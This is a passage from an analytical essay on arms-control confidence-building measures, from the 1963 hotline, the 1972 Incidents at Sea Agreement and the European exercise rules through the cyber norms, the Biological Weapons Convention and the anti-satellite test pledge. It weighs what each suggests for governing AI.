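Other events could also have produced the agreement. An essay in The New York Review of Books credits the shock of the Cuban crisis and Khrushchev's need to escape the expense of the arms race in order to raise living standards. Moscow was also quarrelling openly with China that summer, which made an understanding with Washington more attractive. These causes could have worked together with a public gesture, since a leader who needs an agreement may still hesitate to ask for one, and a gesture by the other side makes asking easier.

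Such gestures are more likely to work when both sides want an agreement, as an earlier failure helps to show. In May 1955 the two sides seemed close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 2011) concludes from declassified American documents that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. Soviet concessions could not produce cooperation while Washington preferred to do without it. In 1963 both governments wanted at least a limited deal, so the exchange of gestures had a better chance.

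### Incidents at sea

The historian David Winkler lists some 250 hostile encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft from 1945 to 1972, according to Bogart's review of *Incidents at Sea*. Crews bumped each other's ships, flew low over them and practised attacks on them. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes at the aircraft carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its entire crew.

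The United States proposed talks that year. The Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and naval officers did most of the work in two nine-day sessions, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, or INCSEA, on 25 May 1972. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, sets out its main rules:

- Ships must keep far enough apart to avoid a collision and must not disrupt the other side's formations.
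- Ships following or watching another vessel must not endanger it.
- Ships and aircraft must not simulate attacks on each other, and aircraft must not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Ships must not shine lights onto the bridge of a passing vessel or launch objects towards it.
- Ships in sight of one another must use agreed signals to make their actions clear.

The agreement set no minimum distance in metres, although the Soviet side had wanted one. The United States also insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines, where it had an advantage it wanted to keep. Neither navy had to reveal secrets or give up ships.

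The two countries sent complaints through naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations met once a year to review them, according to FAS (the Federation of American Scientists). The navies kept these meetings out of the news. A US diplomat who attended two of them in the 1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the rules and promising to punish him, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. An admiral would have found that harder in public. The first review also led the two countries to add a ban on simulated attacks on merchant ships to the agreement in 1973.

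The most striking evidence of the agreement's success is Pedrozo's report that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. But Pedrozo takes this from another author, and it does not fit easily with Winkler's list of some 250 encounters between 1945 and 1972. That is only about nine a year, so the two counts must use different definitions of an incident. Winkler also lists more than 300 incidents after 1972, but that total includes incidents with the Chinese navy and covers more than four decades. Neither set of numbers allows a clean comparison of the years before and after the agreement.

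Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, found that dangerous encounters had already dropped in late 1968 and 1969, partly because of American complaints. They rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held a worldwide exercise with more than 200 ships. Counting from 1970 would therefore make the agreement look more effective than counting from 1969.

The navies' behavior in crises is better evidence. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. The agreement can explain only part of this, because it was just seventeen months old and both governments were already discussing how to end the war.

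The annual meetings also continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the US Navy complained that Soviet forces had repeatedly harassed the *Harlan County*, a ship sent to watch an exercise in the Barents Sea. Some American officials wanted to postpone the Moscow meeting planned for May. A legal adviser argued that this could let the Soviet Union accuse the United States of breaking the agreement, and that the meeting was the right place to complain. Winkler writes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) that the delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainment, and that the Soviet officers replied that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

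In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that the system had "worked very well". One pattern of harassment stopped after the Americans complained about it at a meeting, and they changed how their own aircraft approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also reports a substantial drop in incidents during the agreement's first decade. But some harassment continued. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Soviet Navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery operations.

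The rules did much less where the two governments disagreed about who had a right to be there. In the Black Sea, the United States sent warships close to the Soviet coast to assert a right of passage that Moscow rejected. Aceves (1993), in *Diplomacy at Sea*, describes more than thirty mock missile attacks on two American destroyers in 1979. In 1984 Soviet aircraft fired cannon rounds into the wake of another destroyer, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately struck two American warships inside waters that Moscow claimed. Better signals would not have prevented the 1988 collisions, because they were deliberate, and INCSEA did not cover territorial waters. In 1989 the two governments addressed the underlying dispute by agreeing on a common interpretation of the law of passage.

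Redden and Saunders give three reasons why both sides wanted the agreement: they feared that an incident could escalate, their surveillance operations were becoming more alike, and relations were improving under détente. By 1970 Soviet spy ships and aircraft were operating near American coasts, where the US Navy could harass them in return. A Soviet interpreter said privately that admirals worried about young, inexperienced captains far from home. Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more sceptical in a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*. Zhang reads American records as showing that each government wanted to reduce incidents in the way that best suited its own strategy, and that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension.

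The agreement succeeded at a narrower task, which is compatible with Zhang's reading. The navies remained rivals, but their crews had fewer reasons to mistake surveillance for an attack. McDonnell concludes from nuclear diplomacy that cooperation lasts longest when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other and cheating is hard to hide. The circumstances were favourable by these standards, and a captain who ignored the rules at sea did so in full view of the other navy.

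### Exercises in Europe

On land the main fear was that an exercise might be cover for an invasion. Soviet troops had used manoeuvres to prepare for the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and NATO planners worried about a surprise attack across Germany. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states from Europe and North America promised to give notice of large exercises. They tightened the rules twice in the following years:

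| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exercises that require notice** | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| **Length of notice** | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| **Foreign observers** | By voluntary invitation | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| **Inspections** | None | Up to three a year in each state, with no right of refusal | The same, plus visits to check data on forces |

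The Stockholm rules also covered more Soviet territory, reaching the Ural mountains, whereas the Helsinki rules had applied only to a strip 250 kilometres deep. Stockholm required states to publish a calendar of exercises for the coming year and to announce the largest ones two years ahead. The first Vienna Document, in 1990, added a yearly exchange of data on forces and a procedure by which any state could ask another to explain unusual military activity, with a reply due within 48 hours.

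The Helsinki version worked poorly in a crisis. In September 1981, while the Solidarity movement was challenging communist rule in Poland, the Soviet Union held Zapad-81, an exercise with around 100,000 troops near the Polish border and on the Baltic coast. It announced the exercise but left out the number of troops, which was one of the facts its neighbours most needed. Because notice depended on troop numbers, the rule also missed other dangers. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in Able Archer 83, a headquarters exercise with too few troops in the field to require notice. Some Soviet officials feared that it was cover for a real attack, although historians disagree about how serious the alarm was.

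Inspection made the Stockholm rules much stronger. Soviet governments had resisted it for decades. In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, and the Soviet government rejected the idea within two weeks, as McDonnell recounts. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, came to Stockholm to accept inspections on Soviet soil. A year later American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk.

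Supporters of small steps see the Stockholm rules as preparation for the two large treaties that followed. Fifteen months after Stockholm, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed inspectors to visit missile bases and monitor the gates of a missile factory. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, used data exchanges and inspections to check compliance with limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft. Officers who had worked with the Stockholm rules had practice at receiving foreign inspectors, and their governments had found that a short visit did not expose every secret.

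The dates fit equally well with the explanation that a change in Soviet policy could have produced both the Stockholm agreement and the INF Treaty. The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984 and made little progress for two years. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and in January 1986 he accepted on-site inspection in principle as part of a plan for nuclear disarmament. The small steps are even harder to credit with the CFE Treaty, because by the time it was signed, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe and Germany had reunited. At most, the record shows that Stockholm gave Gorbachev an early way to prove that Soviet policy had changed while giving up fairly little, and gave inspectors some experience that they soon needed.

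### The presidential initiatives of 1991

The four measures described so far did not change the size of the nuclear arsenals. In autumn 1991 the two governments cut weapons without negotiating a treaty. A failed coup against Gorbachev in August had left American officials unsure who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. They worried most about tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range bombs, shells and missiles meant for use in battle) because these seemed easiest to steal if the Soviet Union broke apart.

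President George H. W. Bush decided that negotiations would take too long. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range ground-based missile warheads, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. It would also take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush suggested Soviet steps in return but did not wait for them. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar measures and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of the newly independent Russia, confirmed the Soviet promises and added to them.

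Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* reports that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals up to that time. It cites estimates that the American tactical arsenal fell from 7,165 weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, and that the Soviet, later Russian, arsenal fell from between 15,000 and 21,700 to about 3,590 over the same period. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2018) adds that the whole American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than in any other period.

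The lack of verification also made the reductions hard to confirm. The uncertainty about the Soviet total in 1991 is some 6,700 weapons, more than the entire American reduction. The American record was confusing too. The United States had promised to eliminate its stock of 850 warheads for the Lance missile, but later documents showed that it had dismantled 1,170. Neither country had to exchange data or admit inspectors, and either could abandon its promise without telling the other. Corin notes that the lack of reliable information led to repeated suspicions and occasional accusations of cheating.

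Critics say that the two countries would have retired or withdrawn most of these weapons anyway. American commanders considered nuclear artillery expensive and unreliable, and the United States had retired several other tactical systems before Bush spoke. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the weapons Moscow promised to dismantle were due to become obsolete. Before the coup, the Soviet military had already begun to bring tactical weapons back to Russia from most of the other republics.

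That objection weakens the claim that the initiatives caused the whole reduction, but they still affected its speed and extent. Bush's cuts went further than his military advisers had proposed, and Corin cites an argument that his real aim was to encourage Soviet reductions. Such an offer is easier to make with weapons one no longer values. Each side could also accept some uncertainty about the other, because both kept thousands of long-range weapons and neither expected a war. The initiatives worked at the end of the rivalry, so they are poor evidence of what unverified cuts could do in the middle of one.

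### Did any of this slow the arms race?

When the hotline opened in 1963, the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. The American total peaked at just over 31,000 in 1967 and then slowly declined, but the Soviet total kept rising. In 1975, the year of the Helsinki agreement, the totals were about 27,000 and 19,000. The world total peaked in 1986 at between 64,000 and 70,000, when the United States had about 23,000 and the Soviet Union at least 40,000. The American figures come from declassified records, while the Soviet ones are estimates by outside researchers.

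For more than twenty years, the superpowers talked on the hotline, restrained their navies and announced their military exercises while their combined arsenals roughly doubled. The hotline and INCSEA were aimed at crisis stability and gave neither government a reason to build fewer weapons. The arsenals might have grown even faster without the better relations these measures encouraged, but the totals provide no evidence of this.

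The early treaties were not much better at reducing warheads. On 26 May 1972, one day after signing INCSEA, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Both countries fitted their missiles with several warheads each, and their strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

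SALT I nevertheless capped each side's launchers, which no confidence-building measure could do. Soviet and American planners no longer had to prepare for unlimited growth in the other side's launchers. The launcher freeze and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed the same day, also forbade each side to interfere with the satellites that the other used to check compliance. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the parties to the SALT agreements relied on their own intelligence for verification. This worked because satellites could count missile silos and submarines, although they could not see how many warheads were inside a missile.

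The treaties of the Gorbachev years went further because inspectors could go where satellites could not see:

- The INF Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American.
- The CFE Treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks and 20,000 artillery pieces between the Atlantic and the Urals, and led to the destruction of more than 50,000 major weapons. The Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands more beyond the Urals before it signed.
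- START I, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules.

Numerical limits and inspections let a government disarm without simply trusting its rival, which mattered most for weapons it still valued. Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have mattered less. The US Senate never approved SALT II, the follow-up agreement of 1979, yet the United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to its limits until 1986. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that states comply more because they fear a response in kind than because an agreement is legally binding.

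They also argue that arms control builds on earlier success, and that American-Soviet agreements on strategic weapons led to other agreements. In one of McDonnell's cases, a modest agreement did clear the way for a treaty. Between 1964 and 1966, Washington and Moscow worked out an understanding on American nuclear weapons in NATO countries that kept West Germany from gaining its own. It helped because it settled a specific dispute that had been a major obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. There is less evidence that the hotline or INCSEA led to arms limits in this way, since both began when relations were already improving.

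### What outlasted the treaties

Most of the treaties have since ended. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023.

The Vienna Document still exists, but Russia found ways around it long before it stopped cooperating. It did not require advance notice of exercises that surprised the troops taking part. In February 2014, as Russian forces moved into Crimea, President Vladimir Putin ordered a surprise exercise with 150,000 troops near Ukraine. In 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for a joint exercise, just below the level that required observers. Western governments estimated the true number was far higher.

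When Russian troops gathered around Ukraine in 2021 and early 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna procedure to ask for an explanation. Russia refused to give a satisfactory one and did not attend the meetings that followed. From 2023 it also stopped supplying the yearly data on its forces. The procedure could not prevent an invasion that Russia had chosen to carry out. Russia's refusal to explain gave other governments one more sign that the buildup was not an ordinary exercise, although they had already learned much more from satellites and other intelligence.

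New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to eighteen inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place.

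Some of the smaller arrangements proved more durable. Miller found in 2020 that the hotline had kept operating through every change in relations since 1963. American and Russian naval officers held their INCSEA consultations in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy, five years after Russia seized Crimea. They missed 2020 because of the pandemic and met again in 2021, Defense Mirror reported, although interceptions in the air and at sea had continued. The ban on atmospheric tests has also held among the countries that signed it in 1963.

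An arrangement can last without being important, because a government has little reason to leave one that requires almost nothing of it and limits none of its weapons. The Vienna Document required states to open their exercises to foreign officers, and Russia abandoned that duty when it wanted to hide its plans. The arrangements that lasted served each side's own safety even when relations were hostile. In March 2023, a month after suspending New START, Russia said it would still notify the United States of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. It was at war in Ukraine and had stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces, but it still had an interest in preventing Washington from mistaking a test for an attack.

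## What happened when small steps were tried on cyber, biological and space weapons?

The Cold War measures that lasted dealt mostly with ships and missiles, which a rival could watch much more easily than computer code or microbes. A program that tests a company's defences can also break through them, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. Private firms and universities do much of the work in both fields, so a weapons programme can be hidden among legitimate ones. AI shares these features, so the record on cyber and biological weapons is a closer guide to it than the record on missiles. Satellites are easier to track, but space technology is dual-use too, since an interceptor built to stop a missile can also destroy a satellite.

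Governments have struggled even to define what they want to limit. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) quotes Chris Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, as saying he did not know what a "cyberarm" was because the same code could be used for attack, research or defence. Michael Horowitz made a similar point about AI in a CNAS panel discussion, *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), remarking that "it's not like we had arms control for electricity".

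### Cyber links and norms

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on three communication links for cyber incidents, according to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical data on malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments already staffed around the clock, would carry formal questions about serious incidents. A voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council in a crisis.

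A joint working group held its first meeting that November. Washington suspended the group's parent commission after Russia seized Crimea the following spring, but the link between the risk reduction centres survived. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used the link to complain about malicious activity aimed at state election systems, CyberScoop reported. The administration said in its message that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace and that the United States would hold Russia to that law, according to NBC Philadelphia.

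An intelligence official later called the message "muddled" because it drew no bright line and gave no clear warning of the consequences. The blog post that quoted this criticism, emptywheel's *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016), objected to the leak itself, since governments may write less frankly on a crisis line if they expect their messages to be leaked. Russia gave a noncommittal reply. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the activity "seemed to have curtailed". The decline may have had little to do with the message, because Washington had also accused Russia publicly on 7 October and Russian hackers had stolen the Democratic Party's emails months earlier.

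The two governments had presented the links as a way to prevent misunderstandings. In 2016 American officials were confident they understood what Russia was doing and wanted it to stop, so they used the link to warn Moscow, much as Kosygin had used the hotline in 1967.

In July 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should help each other, for example by answering requests for assistance after an attack or reporting flaws in software. They should not harm another country's emergency response teams, intentionally damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, such as power grids, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts.

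On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to follow these norms. That day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine but not China, focused on communication. It adopted eleven voluntary measures in 2013 and added five in 2016. Members name contact points, explain their national policies and terminology, and consult one another when an incident might cause tension. Russia and Ukraine therefore had agreed ways to discuss a suspicious incident, but these were of little use against deliberate attacks.

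The worst of those attacks came in June 2017. Hackers hid a destructive program, later named NotPetya, in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It disabled banks, government offices and the radiation monitoring computers at Chernobyl, then spread far beyond Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild its network, and the drug company Merck lost production. The White House put the total damage at more than 10 billion dollars.

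In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but Moscow denied responsibility. If they were right, Russia had broken the infrastructure norm less than two years after the General Assembly endorsed it. The response was slow and fairly mild. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018 and charged six Russian officers in October 2020, none of whom has stood trial.

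Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers named by Microsoft, tested the same norm in a different way. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that the group had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers mostly used administrative tools already on the machines, which made them hard to distinguish from ordinary staff. The agencies found little of value to a spy in many of these systems and concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied involvement.

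The norm forbids damage, and Volt Typhoon had not caused any. A government could therefore gain access to a rival's power grid and prepare to shut it down without clearly breaking the norm. The United States had reportedly done something similar in Russia's grid by 2019. Such hidden access is bad for crisis stability, because a government that discovers it during a confrontation can't tell whether an attack is about to begin and may strike first while its own systems still work.

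### The Obama-Xi pledge

The most specific cyber promise came on 25 September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property, such as trade secrets, to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious activity. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review those answers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

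The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Earlier that year the United States had discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the personnel records of more than 21 million people from a government agency. The pledge did not prohibit such a theft, because the records were useful to an intelligence service rather than to a company. According to Rollins and colleagues, Beijing appeared to accept this American distinction between security and commercial espionage for the first time.

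China made the promise under pressure. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing from American companies, the first such case against officials of a foreign state. In April 2015 Obama authorized freezing the assets of foreign hackers and those who profited from their thefts, and shortly before Xi's visit he said he was ready to act against China. Chinese police reportedly arrested several hackers at Washington's request before Xi arrived.

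Intrusions then fell to a very low level. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. It found more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that Beijing appeared to be keeping its word (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

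The timing is a problem for this reading. In FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), the company's analysts dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, perhaps because China wanted to avoid embarrassment. The analysts called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes" and gave three other causes:

- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their cyber units under tighter control. His campaign against corruption also punished officers who used state resources for private gain.
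- Security companies and newspapers had exposed Chinese operations in detail from early 2013, including the work of one army unit in Shanghai.
- The American charges and the threat of sanctions had made commercial theft more costly.

In MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, pointed to the 2014 charges to explain the change. On this view, the pledge was partly a result of the same pressure that had already reduced the hacking. The pledge may still have helped by giving Xi a reason to rein in officers who were stealing on the side and giving Washington a promise to cite.

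The numbers may also exaggerate the decline, because FireEye could count only the break-ins that it or its customers detected. If hackers had become better at hiding, the count would have fallen too. FireEye described one group that replaced its tools with stealthier ones after a public report exposed them. A critic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* also considered the sample too small to establish a trend.

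The hacking did not stop either. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. At one American technology company, a group gathered files on navigation software between August 2015 and March 2016, apparently to steal them. Both the Chinese navy and a Chinese manufacturer could use such software. FireEye noted that nobody can firmly classify a theft of this kind without knowing who ends up with the data. Whether a theft broke the pledge depended on its motive, which outsiders often could not establish.

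The pledge quickly became a precedent. Britain obtained a similar promise from China in October 2015, and the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, endorsed the same principle in November. But this wider support did not keep China to the pledge. In November 2018 the US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, reported that Chinese hacking to steal American technology had "increased in frequency and sophistication" that year. Asked about the report, a Chinese spokesman said trade frictions were natural and called for dialogue, according to KSL's *US says China hacking increasing ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. A month later American prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with stealing from dozens of companies, and officials publicly accused Beijing of breaking the pledge.

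By then the two governments were fighting a trade war. China had made its promise when it could still hope to avoid American economic penalties, but in 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on a large share of Chinese exports anyway. That left China with less to gain from continued restraint, and in a repeated exchange, having less to gain makes cheating more attractive. China's civilian intelligence service had also taken over much of the hacking from the army and was harder to catch, so some of the apparent relapse may be theft that had never stopped.

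### A biological treaty without inspectors

With biological weapons, governments took the opposite approach and began with a comprehensive ban. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, and 189 states now belong to it. President Richard Nixon had prepared the way in November 1969, when he renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed without waiting for the Soviet Union.

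The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, then including the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation. Leaving out inspections made agreement easier at a time when many officials thought biological weapons had little military value and did not consider inspections worth a long fight.

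The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which appeared to develop medicines and vaccines for civilian use. Its scientists secretly worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people at the programme's height. Former Soviet scientists later said that many of their superiors had never believed Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans had hidden a programme. Nixon had given up real weapons, but Moscow could not verify this, so his gesture did little to reassure it.

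Even a fatal accident did not expose the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation under the treaty. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The truth began to come out only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Russia then agreed to reciprocal visits with the United States and Britain, but these broke down within a few years, and Western inspectors never saw the main military sites.

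The history of the biological weapons ban is a problem for supporters of a comprehensive AI treaty. The ban was legally binding, covered the whole class of weapons and was supported by almost every major power, yet a founding member ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for about two decades after signing. The treaty provided no way to inspect laboratories, and its broad coverage and legal force could not make up for that.

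In 1986, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention added a small step to the treaty by agreeing to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The reports cover high-security laboratories, biodefence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. The Soviet Union filed them from 1987 but left out its offensive programme, which did not appear in the reports until Russia acknowledged in 1992 that it had existed.

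More states are filing confidence-building reports under the Biological Weapons Convention. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counted 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had filed for that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, partly because the support unit had trained officials from many countries.

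It is less clear that anyone uses the reports. At a briefing recorded in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), the head of the unit presented a survey of about 60 national officials responsible for the treaty. Only 7 per cent regularly looked at other countries' reports, and 59 per cent rarely or never did. Independent scientists could not examine about 65 per cent of the reports filed in 2025, because these were open only to other governments. The forms have changed little since 1991. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, also raise doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate.

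The head of the unit told members that the reports were no substitute for verification and had not been designed to assess compliance. They are useful in a more modest way, because a government filling in the forms must find out which laboratories in its country do sensitive work, and ministries that rarely speak to each other have to share information. This may help an honest government discover a problem, but it doesn't prevent a dishonest government from leaving the problem out of its report.

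Efforts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have failed so far. Members negotiated a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected it, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose American biodefence and commercial secrets. The members didn't return seriously to the subject until 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. In December 2025 a three-day annual meeting ended on its first day because of Russia's procedural objections. CBW Events reported that no other speaker explicitly supported them. Its paper *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) says that delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of a draft report by August 2026. The hard questions remained, and the draft mostly sets up further discussion of verification. The last session was due to open on 7 December. An Italian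 diplomat who had chaired the 2022 conference warned that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit for preventing the spread of biological weapons that many people had feared. No government openly defends having them, and Soviet leaders went to great lengths to hide theirs. But military doubts about weapons that can infect one's own troops probably also discouraged other states, so it is hard to say how much the ban itself achieved.

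### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to their target without first entering orbit. When such a missile hits a satellite, it leaves fragments that can circle the Earth for years, fast enough for even a small one to wreck another spacecraft.

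Four countries had destroyed satellites this way: the United States in 1985 and 2008, China in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in November 2021. The Chinese test left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The Russian test left more than 1,500 and forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to shelter in their capsules.

Harris asked other countries to make the same promise. Canada followed within weeks, then New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea. On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to join. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. By late 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union, but only the United States among them had ever carried out such a test.

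Russia and China objected that the pledge let the United States keep its weapons. They preferred their own draft treaty, first presented in 2008, which would ban placing weapons in space and using force against satellites. The United States replied that their treaty had no means of verification and would let states keep building ground-based missiles like those China and Russia had tested. The dispute resembles the wider argument about AI, except that here Russia and China wanted the comprehensive treaty and the United States offered the small step.

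The United States gave up little by making its pledge. It had shown in 2008 that a ship-based missile defence interceptor could hit a satellite, and it didn't need to prove this again. The pledge also allows a country to fire a missile at an empty point in space, which tests most of the weapon without making debris. It therefore protects the orbits everyone uses but barely limits anyone's ability to attack satellites in a war.

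No country is known to have carried out a destructive test of this kind between the pledge and the middle of 2025. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the pledge worked, because such tests were already rare. There were four between January 2007 and April 2022, or about one every four years. If tests had continued at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next three years would have been about 45 per cent. If the rate is measured from just after the American test of 1985, it is lower, and the chance rises to about 70 per cent. Russia and China may also have stopped because, like the United States, they had already learned what they needed.

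States also have other ways to attack satellites. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers in Europe to a commercial satellite. Western governments blamed Russia. The attack left the satellite intact, so the pledge would not have covered it. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Moscow denied.

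### Comparing the results

| Measure | Clarity of the line | Visibility of a breach | Cost of restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UN norm on critical infrastructure, 2015** | Clear for damage, unclear for hidden access | Damage shows at once, but hidden access can last for years | High, because states want the option in a war | Serious breaches from the start |
| **Obama-Xi pledge, 2015** | Often unclear, because it depends on motive | Partial, with delays in tracing the hackers | Substantial for China | Fewer detected intrusions, after an earlier decline, then a relapse by 2018 |
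| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | Clear for weapons, less clear for research | Very low | Low for the United States, high in Soviet eyes | A vast secret Soviet programme, but few states with weapons |
| **Anti-satellite test pledge, 2022** | Clear | High, because many countries can track the debris | Low | No known test to mid-2025, but Russia, China and India have not joined |

The visibility of a breach predicts these results best. A ban on all biological weapons is the kind of simple limit Schelling favored, but the Soviet Union violated it for years because it expected to escape detection. The Obama-Xi pledge was much harder to apply, yet China seems to have held back for a time, when American investigators could trace break-ins to named officers. Anti-satellite tests are the easiest to see, and compliance has been best there.

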